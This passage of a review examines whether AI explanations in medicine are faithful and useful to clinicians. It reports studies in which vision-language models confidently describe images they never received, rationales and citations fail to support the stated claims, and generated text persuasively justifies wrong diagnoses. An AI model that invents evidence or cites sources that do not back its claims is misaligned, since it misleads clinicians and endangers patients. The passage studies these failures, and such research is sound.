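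These methods require a lot of computation and are hard to apply to the largest models. They also usually examine one word or word fragment at a time, whereas a step in an argument may take several sentences. A hospital that uses a commercial model over the internet usually can't run these tests because it has no access to the model's internal numbers.

Researchers do not yet seem to have altered a clinical model's internal representations to test whether its stated reasoning is faithful. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) found no such study in their review, *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, though the review was not exhaustive. They found only one clinical study that removed evidence or reasoning steps, but Afolabi and colleagues and Bolla and colleagues have each published one, and *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) describes itself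 as another audit of this kind.

*PSF-Med* examines the internal workings of MedGemma but doesn't test its written reasoning. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) cites a study of the internal causes of variation in clinical reasoning. For the woman with the cough, a direct test would identify the language model's features for fever and lung opacity and switch them off separately and together. It would then compare the effect on the model's diagnosis with the reasons the model had written.

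## Checks on described images and cited sources

A hospital that can't examine a model's internal numbers can still check what the model's text refers to. If a rationale describes an opacity or cites a guideline, someone can look for the opacity on the film and read the guideline.

### Descriptions of images nobody supplied

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models, which accept both images and text, about images without supplying any. The Stanford-led team wrote 200 questions, ten in each of 20 categories, from chest X-rays and skin lesions to birds and licence plates. One question was "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?"

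GPT-5 then classified each reply. A reply counted as a mirage if it confidently described an image the model had never received, without mentioning that the image was missing or expressing any doubt. Every model tested, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. The companies have since released newer models.

The replies were detailed. When asked about a brain scan, Gemini 3 Pro reported a large stroke on the left side and named the artery involved. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and each listed microscopic features that would support its answer.

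A common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the mirage rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. Mirages were less common in the companies' chat apps than in developer interfaces, but adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" made the rates similar. Hospital software would create the same situation if it lost a film but still listed an attachment.

To see which diseases the models invented, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from each of five missing images: a chest X-ray, a brain MRI, a heart tracing, a pathology slide and a photograph of a mole. They made each request 200 times. "Normal" was among the most frequent answers, but the model named a disease more often than it answered "normal". The diseases included heart attacks and melanoma, which need urgent attention. The test used only one model, and the prompt falsely stated that an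 image was attached. Asking for a "final diagnosis" may also encourage a model to name a disease.

### High scores without images

The researchers also tested four models on six standard benchmarks, three of them medical, with and without the images. Without the images, each model kept 70% to 80% of its accuracy on average. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across the benchmarks and was highest for the medical ones.

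Part of that accuracy comes from guessing. One of the medical benchmarks has only yes-or-no questions, so a model that scored 75% with images and guessed at random without them would keep two-thirds of its accuracy. MedXpertQA-MM, a set of expert-level medical questions with five options each, is more informative because random guessing gives only 20%. The next table is calculated from the study's published counts for three of the models.

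| Model | Correct without images | Correct with images | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% |

All three did far better than guessing, presumably because many questions describe the patient in words. But the bottom row conflicts with one of the study's main claims, that accuracy without images always exceeded the accuracy gained by adding them. Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.9% without images, and adding them raised its score by 39.9 percentage points.

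Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model, with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions about chest radiographs from the ReXVQA benchmark, with every image removed. On questions held out from training, it outscored all the leading vision-language models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote rationales describing visual findings, and the researchers could not distinguish some of these rationales from the benchmark's reference explanations.

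This result shows that a model can produce a correct answer and a convincing visual rationale without an image, so neither the answer nor the rationale can establish that a model used one. It doesn't show that the small model reads films better than a radiologist, because the model had learned patterns in the way the benchmark's questions and answers were written, which would not help with a new patient.

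To find questions that models can answer from the text alone, benchmark designers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. GPT-5.1 scored lower with that instruction than when it received the same questions with no mention of the missing image. Designers who rely on the instruction may therefore miss some of these questions.

### Comparing the real image with none and with another

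A model that describes an absent image may still use an image when it has one, and Asadi and colleagues say they do not claim that models never use images. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) suggests why a model can do both. Training data never contain missing or mismatched images, so training does not discourage a model from filling in the image that the question makes most likely. The paper also shows how a model could learn to ignore images. If the questions' wording nearly determines the answers, a model that uses only the text can fit the training data almost as well as one that also uses the images.

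To tell these models apart, researchers have to ask the same question with the patient's image, with no image, and with another patient's image. Suppose the woman with the cough has an opacity in her right lung, and the question is whether the image shows one. The other patient's lungs are clear.

| Model | Her film | No film | Other patient's film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the film and notices when it is missing | Yes | "I need the film" | No |
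| Uses the film but invents one when it is missing | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ignores the film | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The two lower models behave the same when the film is missing and differ only when they are given the other patient's film. Researchers need many such questions, because a model may also misread a film or change its answer at random.

*Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation* (2026) reports this comparison for yes-or-no questions, averaged over 21 combinations of model and dataset.

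| Image supplied | Correct | Same answer as with the real image | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 76.2% | | 0.87 |
| None | 54.4% | 60.4% | 0.79 |
| Black | 54.0% | 57.3% | 0.79 |
| Random | 56.0% | 61.9% | 0.90 |

The real images raised accuracy by at least 20 percentage points, so on average the models used them. Without the right image, the models kept around 60% of their original answers. This is only a little more than chance, although the paper emphasises how large the fraction is, because two unrelated sets of yes-or-no answers with these proportions of "yes" would agree about half the time. The confidence figures are more worrying for a clinician, because confidence was highest with a random image, so she could not have used it to detect that the tool had received the wrong film.

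A random image may also be too easy to recognise as wrong. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) proposes a harder substitute, an image that closely resembles the original but has a different correct answer. It also proposes cutting the original into small squares and shuffling them, which keeps the local texture but destroys the anatomy.

Another test is to erase the finding and leave the rest of the image alone. In *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), nine leading models still reported between 41.1% and 61.6% of the findings that researchers had erased. This is more direct evidence against the models than the missing-image test, because they were given an image that did not support the answer. However, an imperfect erasure can leave other signs of the disease, and the paper concludes that someone has to check for them.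 A small model trained on edited images reported only 9.6% of the erased findings.

Image use also appears to vary by subject in the Stanford data. Asadi and colleagues dropped every question that any of three models had answered correctly without images, which removed about three-quarters of each benchmark they cleaned. With images, the models answered 39% to 52% of the remaining MedXpertQA-MM questions correctly, whereas a model that ignored the images would mostly have repeated its earlier mistakes. On the remaining microscopy questions, which also have five options, they scored 15% to 23%, about what guessing would give.

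### Signals inside the model

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of mirages in models that did have the image. They asked each question with and without the image. They labelled the response given with the image "mirage-like" if both responses gave the same answer in similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if the model without the image said it could not answer. They left out the remaining cases as ambiguous.

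They also reworded each question four times, because a small wording change could move a response from one group to the other. This gave them pairs of responses about the same image and nearly the same question. They then trained probes, like the one in the knee radiograph study, to predict the label from the network's internal numbers.

On these pairs, the basic probe was right 57% to 75% of the time when it used the main stream of numbers passing between the network's layers, and 81% of the time in one test on another part of the network. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. A program given only the responses' text generally did worse than the probe. The network's state therefore contains some information about which kind of response it is producing, even when the image is present.

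A second type of probe, which compared the network's state with and without the image, was right up to 98% of the time. That accuracy may be partly due to the test's design, because the labels also come from comparing the model with and without the image.

The labels are the study's main weakness. If the woman's film shows a typical pneumonia and the question contains a hint of it, either the image or the text is enough to produce the answer, so a model that uses the film will give the same answer as one that uses only the text. Some responses labeled "mirage-like" may therefore have used the image. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are approximate and their evidence is correlational. They did not alter the internal signal to see whether the answer changed.

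They also suggest that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the wording alone, while in the other it builds a false picture internally and answers from that. To measure how much the wording helps, they calculated

PHI = log p(correct answer | question) − log p(correct answer | "What is the answer?").

For one of the models, the average was 1.20 on a general academic benchmark, meaning the question's text typically multiplied the probability of the correct answer by about 3.3. On a set of radiology questions the average was −0.41, so the text alone made the correct answer less likely. The probes usually worked best on the radiology questions, and the researchers hypothesize that mirages there come mostly from false internal pictures. If so, rewriting the questions to remove clues would not prevent them.

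### Four questions about a citation

Some clinical tools attach citations to their answers. Suppose the language model in the constructed case writes that uncomplicated pneumonia needs five days of antibiotics and links to a guideline. *When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes three questions about such a link: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation. If the citation is also judged as an explanation of the model, a fourth question is whether the source influenced the answer.

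| Question | How to check | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Open the link | The address is invented |
| Does it support the sentence? | Read the cited passage | The guideline recommends seven days |
| Is it good evidence? | Check its date, methods and patients | The guideline covers only children |
| Did it influence the answer? | Alter the source and run the model again | The guideline now recommends seven days, but the answer is still five |

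A clinician can answer the first three questions herself. The fourth requires an experiment on the system, like the hint tests on written reasoning.

### How often the sources support the text

Wu, Wu and colleagues built the SourceCheckup system to answer the second question on a large scale (*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, 2025). An earlier version of the study, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), describes how the system works.

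1. GPT-4 writes a question based on a medical web page, such as one from the Mayo Clinic.
2. The model being tested answers it and lists its sources.
3. GPT-4 divides the answer into separate statements, and the system downloads the sources.
4. GPT-4 compares every statement with every source. A statement counts as supported if at least one source backs it.

An answer with four statements and two sources therefore requires eight comparisons. If three of the statements have support, the statement score is 75%, but the answer is not fully supported. The scoring is lenient in one respect, because a source counts even if the model cited it for a different sentence. In the earlier version, GPT-4's verdicts matched the majority view of three doctors for 88% of 284 statement-source pairs.

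The 2025 study covered seven models, 800 questions and about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources, which sometimes contradicted them. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the answers were not fully supported. Web search had mostly solved the more basic problem of broken links. The 2024 models without it gave working links only 40% to 70% of the time.

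Newer systems still often make statements that their cited sources don't support. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, entered 3,611 health questions into Google in September 2026 and examined the AI Overviews, the generated summaries above the search results. An automated classifier found support for 47.1% of the statements it could check against their cited pages. The classifier was stricter than human readers, and correcting for this raised the estimate to 56.7%, with a plausible range of 45% to 69%. One overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which none of the cited pages advised.

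A further 20.8% of all statements were factual claims with no citation. Overviews that cited nothing were most common for the questions the researchers classed as high-risk (17.6%). The cited pages scored slightly lower than Google's ordinary top results on four of six credibility measures. AI Overviews are a consumer product, so these figures may not apply to tools built for doctors.

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied one such tool, OpenEvidence, in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. In blinded comparisons, 149 American physicians judged its answers against those of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. OpenEvidence came first for accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, ease of verification and completeness. Its largest lead was in source quality, where its share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 38.8 percentage points.

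That result doesn't show whether OpenEvidence's citations support its statements. In the main analysis, the physicians saw the answers without the citations, so they judged source quality from the text alone. Results were similar for a second group who saw the citations, but the physicians were asked for their preferences, not to check each statement. Half of the comparisons took about two minutes or less, which leaves little time to read references. OpenEvidence ran the survey, and only 1.2% of the physicians it contacted completed it. In *Promise or Precaution*, eleven clinicians in six countries rated OpenEvidence's answers to searches on ten common conditions, and they too graded the output as a whole.

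*Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) describes a more direct check for a system that cites documents from a patient's record. Two reviewers split 96 answers, opened the cited reports with the relevant passages highlighted, and judged whether these fully supported each answer, regardless of whether it was correct. When support was lacking, they recorded whether the system had failed to find the right document, found it but misused it, or answered a question that the record could not settle.

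### Using a citation without knowing how the model used it

The fourth question also applies to the AI Overviews. Agnoli and colleagues graded them against physicians' criteria and found no relationship between how well the cited pages supported an overview and how accurate or complete it was. Overviews without citations scored about the same as those with them (40.4% and 39.2% of the available points). The model may have answered mostly from what it learned in training, or written the answer first and then found pages to match. The sources may also have been out of date. The researchers say they cannot distinguish these explanations from their data and would need to compare the model's answers with and without access to the sources.

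Even if the model found the guideline only after it had written "five days", the clinician can open the guideline and see whether it recommends five days. She can also check a citation to the patient's record, for example by confirming that the temperature was 38.6 °C. An unfaithful heatmap gives her less to check. She can look for disease in the coloured area, but the map contains no medical claim to compare with a source.

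This benefit depends on someone opening the source. Some primary care physicians interviewed for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* said that checking a tool's references gave them a sense of security. A link alone should not provide that security when error rates are like those of the AI Overviews.

Checking the citation also doesn't establish that the advice fits the patient. The guideline may support five days of antibiotics for pneumonia, but the woman may have a partially collapsed lung instead. Checking citations doesn't reveal what the answer leaves out either, because an omission has no citation to check. Missing content, rather than stated errors, accounted for 89% of the accuracy points that the AI Overviews lost.

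## Experiments with clinicians and lay users

A clinician can confirm that the citations support every sentence of an explanation and still decide no better than she would have from the conclusion alone. To find out whether an explanation output is useful, researchers have to give it to people and count their mistakes. They have done this with dermatologists, radiologists, family doctors and members of the public, and the results seem to conflict.

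### What to compare

The most informative comparison is between people who see a system's advice with an explanation and people who see the advice alone. Comparing explained advice with no AI cannot separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice. Researchers also need to score decisions separately for right and wrong advice, because an explanation can improve decisions in one case and worsen them in the other.

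Suppose, with invented numbers, that clinicians read 100 films with a pneumonia tool that is right about 80 of them and wrong about 20.

| What clinicians saw | Correct when the tool was right (80 films) | Correct when it was wrong (20 films) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60 | 12 | 72 |
| The tool's conclusion | 70 | 8 | 78 |
| Its conclusion and a heatmap | 75 | 3 | 78 |

The heatmap made clinicians follow the tool more often, which led to five more correct diagnoses and five more errors, so the total number of correct diagnoses did not change. In a study without the middle row, six additional correct diagnoses would appear to come from the heatmap, although the conclusion alone produced the same improvement.

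The balance depends on how often the tool is right. Let a be the tool's accuracy, G the percentage points that the explanation adds to clinicians' accuracy when the tool is right, and L the points it takes away when the tool is wrong. The net effect is

aG − (1 − a)L.

In the table, G is 6.25 and L is 25, so the effect is 0.8 × 6.25 − 0.2 × 25 = 0. If clinicians reacted the same way to a tool that was right 90% of the time, the heatmap would add about 3 points. It would subtract about 3 points if the tool was right 70% of the time.

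Researchers call accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance. An explanation that only makes a tool more convincing will reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance. Ideally, an explanation would reduce both by helping people tell right advice from wrong.

### How strongly wrong advice influences radiologists

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) considers an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest measurement of it. In the experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, the standard grade of suspicion for breast cancer. They believed a new AI product was suggesting the categories, but the researchers had simulated the product. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct so that the product would seem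 credible, and made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct with a right suggestion | Correct with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions best, but even they graded fewer than half of those mammograms correctly. The table compares wrong suggestions with right ones, so the drop in accuracy combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the loss of any help from right ones. Sánchez also points out that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems hospitals use, and that no patient depended on the readings. The experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how often a real product would mislead them.

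A tool can also mislead its users by failing to flag a cancer. In another study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. An explanation might do little to prevent such errors, because a tool that finds no cancer usually has no suspicious region to highlight.

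In a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, those given language-model advice with deliberately inserted errors reasoned less accurately than those given the unaltered advice. The course did not prevent this effect but may have reduced it. The trial could not test this because it had no untrained group. People may also respond to wrong advice in much the same way whatever its source. In one experiment, the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert.

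### Melanoma and the value of a second look

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) asked 76 dermatologists to judge 16 magnified photographs of skin lesions, eight of melanomas and eight of harmless moles. In one phase, the dermatologists saw only the AI's diagnosis. In the other, they also saw a description of a feature that supported it, with the relevant area marked on the photograph.

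The dermatologists' average balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to melanomas and moles, was 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7% with the explanation as well. The difference was statistically significant but small, equivalent to each dermatologist classifying less than half a photograph more correctly on average. With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. Years of experience did not predict who benefited.

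The study's main weakness is the order of the phases. Everyone judged the photographs first with the plain diagnosis and then again with explanations. A second look or more practice could therefore have produced some or all of the gain. Chanda and colleagues reply that physicians are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before, though their evidence comes from radiology. Practice could also help even someone who remembered none of the photographs. A fairer design would have given half the dermatologists the explanations first.

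The headline figures also pool cases where the AI's advice was right with cases where it was wrong. In the eye-tracking data, dermatologists agreed with the AI in 644 of 753 cases when they saw only its diagnosis, and in 658 when they also saw explanations. The AI was fairly accurate, so following it slightly more often could explain part of the improvement, even if the explanations did not help anyone spot its errors.

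The study also does not show that dermatologists benefited from seeing the steps behind a diagnosis. The researchers adapted an earlier concept bottleneck model, which computes its conclusion from named findings. To improve accuracy, they gave the new version separate outputs for the diagnosis and the visual features. The new model therefore does not compute its diagnosis from the features shown beside it, and correcting a feature would not change the diagnosis.

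An earlier study by the same group found that explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. Chanda and colleagues suggest that it showed too many explanations, including some in which the model had little confidence, whereas the new study showed only those in which the model was most confident. The earlier study also asked dermatologists to do more, such as rating their trust in each diagnosis.

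### Boxes and examples on chest films

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* describes an experiment with 106 radiologists and 117 doctors from internal and emergency medicine. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, the non-radiologists read the films significantly better when the AI's advice came with annotations, while the radiologists improved only slightly. The radiologists were already right about most of the films, so they had less room to improve. The result covers only correct advice, so it gives G but not L.

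An experiment published in 2024 compared two kinds of explanation among 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists. Each physician read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI, which was wrong about two of them. One group saw boxes around the areas that supposedly led to the advice. The other saw a typical example of the suggested diagnosis beside the patient's X-ray.

| Advice | Correct diagnoses with boxes | Correct diagnoses with examples |
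|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

When the advice was right, physicians did significantly better with boxes than with examples. The difference was large for a rib fracture, which 64% diagnosed correctly with a box and 46% with an example. A fracture is easy to overlook, so the box may have helped by showing physicians where to look. A collapsed lung on the right side left little room for improvement, because 97% of both groups diagnosed it correctly.

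When the advice was wrong, both groups were wrong about three-quarters of the time. The difference between them could have been due to chance, and the researchers acknowledge that they had too few such cases to detect a modest effect. Physicians shown boxes sided with the advice faster, whether it was right or wrong. This suggests that the boxes encouraged reliance without checking, although the physicians did not rate advice with boxes as significantly more useful.

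The experiment had no group that saw the conclusion alone, so it cannot show whether either explanation was better than none. Radiologists drew the boxes and chose the examples to imitate a high-performing system. A computed heatmap would often mark the location less accurately, as the comparisons with specialists' outlines showed.

### Brain scans and advice that doctors ignore

Doctors also reject AI advice that would have helped them. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) tested 125 radiologists, other physicians and medical trainees from ten countries. Each participant examined the same 50 head scans for bleeding in three sessions: one without AI, one with the AI's prediction, and one with the prediction and annotations on the scan.

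This design provides all three rows of the invented pneumonia table, and each participant serves as their own comparison. Annotations reduced under-reliance and improved performance and confidence, especially on difficult scans that showed bleeding. Under-reliance did more harm overall than over-reliance.

Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, gives further figures from the version published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. With correct, annotated advice, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI. At that ratio, a doctor who would have been right 80% of the time alone would be right 88% of the time. But the ratio doesn't isolate the effect of the annotations, because it compares annotated advice with no AI rather than with unannotated advice. It also leaves out cases where the advice was wrong. The annotations did not make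 reading significantly faster, perhaps because doctors spent time checking them.

Because the AI was right about 80% of the scans, under-reliance can cause more errors in total than over-reliance, even if a doctor is more likely to accept a piece of wrong advice than to reject a piece of right advice. Out of 50 scans, for example, she would receive right advice on 40 and wrong advice on 10. She would make six errors if she rejected 15% of the right advice and five if she accepted half of the wrong advice.

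Other experiments also found that doctors often fail to use good advice. *Calibrating Reliance* reports simulations with more than 300 medical professionals, who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. The advice raised their accuracy by only 2 percentage points on average, and failing to use it was a more common and damaging problem than trusting it too much.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings, although the two overlap. If a radiologist and an AI both suspect pneumonia because of the same opacity, their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate signs would be.

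An explanation could in principle help with this second mistake. If it showed that the AI had relied on the same opacity as the radiologist, she would know not to count it twice. If it showed that the AI had used something she had missed, she could give the prediction more weight. Both inferences require a faithful explanation, so one that merely looked right could make her reasoning worse. Agarwal and colleagues provided predictions and information about the patient's background in their experiment, and only the background information improved performance on average.

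### Explanations as a safeguard

In a 2023 experiment, Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians predictions from deliberately biased models, with and without heatmaps. The biased predictions made the clinicians less accurate, and the heatmaps did not significantly reduce this loss of accuracy. The experiment tested a common argument for explainable AI, that explanations will help clinicians catch a faulty model.

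One objection is that this test used heatmaps, a weak form of explanation, so it does not rule out that better explanations could help. With a heatmap, the clinician must notice that the highlighted area is irrelevant and conclude that she should ignore the prediction. In the dog-breed test by Adebayo and colleagues, users who had not been warned about shortcuts doubted a faulty model but did not reject it. A biased model's heatmap may also cover the right organ, which gives the clinician no warning.

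Sánchez hypothesizes that advice helps most when a clinician can check it easily, and notes that no trial has tested this. If a tool marks a possible polyp during a colonoscopy, the doctor can look at the spot. If a language model produces an argument for a rare diagnosis, checking the argument can take as much thought as making the diagnosis. The hypothesis would fit the results of a trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could have been due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

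### The pattern across 51 studies

For *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) searched five databases for studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations of medical images, and included 51 studies. Of the 192 papers they rejected after reading the full text, 90 had not involved health professionals in evaluating the explanations.

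In several of the included studies, explanations based on similar examples or named concepts were associated with better results on both subjective and objective measures. Heatmaps and other attribution methods more often improved clinicians' opinions of a system, but the effect of these methods on decisions was less clear. Ud Din and colleagues call the evidence "methodologically fragile" and say only that the type of explanation may influence the outcome.

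Caution is justified in interpreting these results because the studies differed in their tasks, models and participants as well as in their explanations. Some only asked clinicians to rate heatmaps, without a comparison, which measures how plausible the heatmaps seem rather than how useful they are. Sample size was also a concern, and Ud Din and colleagues classed any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias, however good its design.

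In the experiment with 220 physicians, boxes worked better than examples, which seems to contradict this pattern. But the boxes came from radiologists who knew the diagnosis, while most attribution methods compute their maps from a network. Together, the results suggest that pointing to the right place helps, and that ordinary heatmaps may not point there reliably enough.

An average can also hide large differences between clinicians. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues studied a model that estimates the age of a pregnancy from an ultrasound image and explains its estimates by comparison with stored examples. The explanations affected clinicians differently, and some did worse with them. The 20 dermatologists whose accuracy fell in the melanoma study may be another example, although with only 16 photographs each, chance alone would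 make some scores fall.

### Written explanations for lay users and family doctors

Two experiments published in 2026 reached apparently opposite conclusions about written explanations, which are easier to read than heatmaps. The preprint *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, in which 623 people without medical training judged whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 photographs, and the AI was right about 10 of them.

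Everyone saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. Depending on their group, they also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, a written explanation from the language model GPT-4V, or nothing else. The next table shows how much accuracy changed, in percentage points, when people who had first judged a photograph without the AI then saw its output.

| What lay users saw | All advice | Right advice | Wrong advice |
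|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With heatmap | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar photographs | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Every explanation format increased both the benefit of right advice and the harm of wrong advice, and written explanations did so most. The increase in harm over the prediction alone was statistically significant for written explanations, but overall accuracy did not differ significantly between formats. In the income-judging experiment, high confidence scores similarly made people more likely to follow a wrong answer.

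Compared with the prediction alone, a written explanation raised people's accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right (G) and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong (L). If people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, the explanation would stop helping on average once the AI's accuracy fell below about 58%. But this average gives missed melanomas and false alarms equal weight, although a patient would not consider them equally serious. Most of the improvement came from recognising harmless moles.

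Lay users were poor judges of the explanations. Three dermatologists graded each explanation for correctness and informativeness. When the AI was right, low-graded written explanations helped lay users more than low-graded heatmaps or similar photographs did. When the AI was wrong, the text rarely included invented features, but it often described ambiguous ones as signs of disease. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V supported the error by pointing out that the mole's two halves did not match.

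GPT-4V was justifying another model's prediction, as the language model did in the constructed pneumonia case. Lay users who found the text convincing had therefore learned nothing about why the classifier made that prediction.

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task: naming up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, chosen from hundreds of skin diseases. Without AI, their first choice was right 11.5% of the time, and seeing the AI's output raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average. The gain was about 26 points for physicians who saw the prediction alone and about 18 for those who also saw a written explanation.

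HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone, but in the preprint the gap of about 8 points between the two formats was not statistically significant (p = 0.268). The study provides no good evidence that written explanations help these physicians name the right disease, and it doesn't establish that they do harm.

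Written explanations had one measurable benefit for the physicians, whose confidence matched their accuracy better than it did without AI (a correlation of 0.49 instead of 0.08). A doctor who knows when she is likely to be wrong can refer the patient to a dermatologist. For lay users, written explanations made their confidence a worse guide to their accuracy when the AI was wrong.

### How resilient the physicians were

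Wrong AI predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that medical expertise acted as a "cognitive firewall" that protected them. Another possible explanation is that the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time to begin with, so their accuracy could not fall by more than 11.5 percentage points. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have followed bad advice without changing her score.

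To separate the effect of expertise from the difficulty of the task, the researchers also gave the task to 320 medical students. They labelled participants "deferential" if they were right only when the AI was right. After adjustment, the share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians.

However, the "deferential" label partly measures skill. Physicians saw only two or three wrong AI predictions each, on average. A physician who ignored the AI on those cases and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a three-in-four chance of getting all of them wrong. She would then count as deferential if she had been right about any other case. Students who knew less dermatology could be labelled deferential more often even if they relied on the AI no more than physicians did. The same problem affects the finding that deferential people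 had lower accuracy to begin with.

A better measure would be how often people changed their answer to match the AI's, counted separately for right and wrong predictions. It would also detect physicians who switched from one wrong answer to another.

### Written reasoning for radiologists

In the other experiment published in 2026, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 published cases, for a total of 2,020 assessments. Every case included a short clinical description and at least one CT or MRI image, and the radiologists typed their diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. One group worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats, and the researchers did not correct its errors.

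| GPT-4's advice | Radiologists' gain over no AI | GPT-4's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with a brief reason or none | 5.0 points | 75% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, with short reasons | 2.5 points | 65% for the top diagnosis |
| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 80% |

Only the step-by-step format produced a clear improvement over working without AI. Radiologists who saw it were the most likely to follow correct advice, while those who saw the list of five diagnoses were the most likely to follow wrong advice. The list included the correct diagnosis in 80% of cases, but a list can narrow a reader's attention to the diagnoses on it, which is a risk when the correct one is missing.

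These results suggest that reasoning can reduce under-reliance without increasing over-reliance. They don't show that the reasoning was faithful, because radiologists could check the claimed findings against the scan whether or not it was.

### Why the two experiments differ

The figures most often quoted for the two studies come from different comparisons. The 12.2-point gain is for written reasoning compared with no AI. The comparison closest to the dermatology study is between written reasoning and a single diagnosis with little or no rationale, where the gain was 7.2 points. In the dermatology study, physicians with written explanations did about 8 points worse than those with the prediction alone, but that difference could have been due to chance. The two studies may therefore disagree much less than the most quoted figures suggest.

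Expertise does not explain the contrast by itself. If knowledge made written explanations unnecessary, radiologists working in their own field should have gained less than family doctors identifying skin diseases from photographs. General radiologists and subspecialists also benefited from step-by-step reasoning to a broadly similar degree. Expertise may determine whether a reader can check the reasoning. A radiologist can look for a described lesion on the scan and knows what it would mean, whereas a lay person may see an "irregular border" only because the text mentions one.

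The tasks also differed in how much information was available for the written reasoning. The radiology cases included a clinical description, so the text could connect a patient's symptoms with a finding on the scan, but the skin photographs came without any history. Describing the colour and edges of a rash may do little to distinguish diseases that look alike, and a family doctor can already see these features.

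The two studies also produced their text differently. In the radiology experiment, GPT-4 generated both the diagnosis and the reasoning, so radiologists might have recognized a wrong diagnosis from errors in the reasoning. In the dermatology experiment, GPT-4V had to justify whatever the classifier predicted, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have encouraged a confident tone. Neither experiment varied how the text was produced, so the effect of this difference is unknown.

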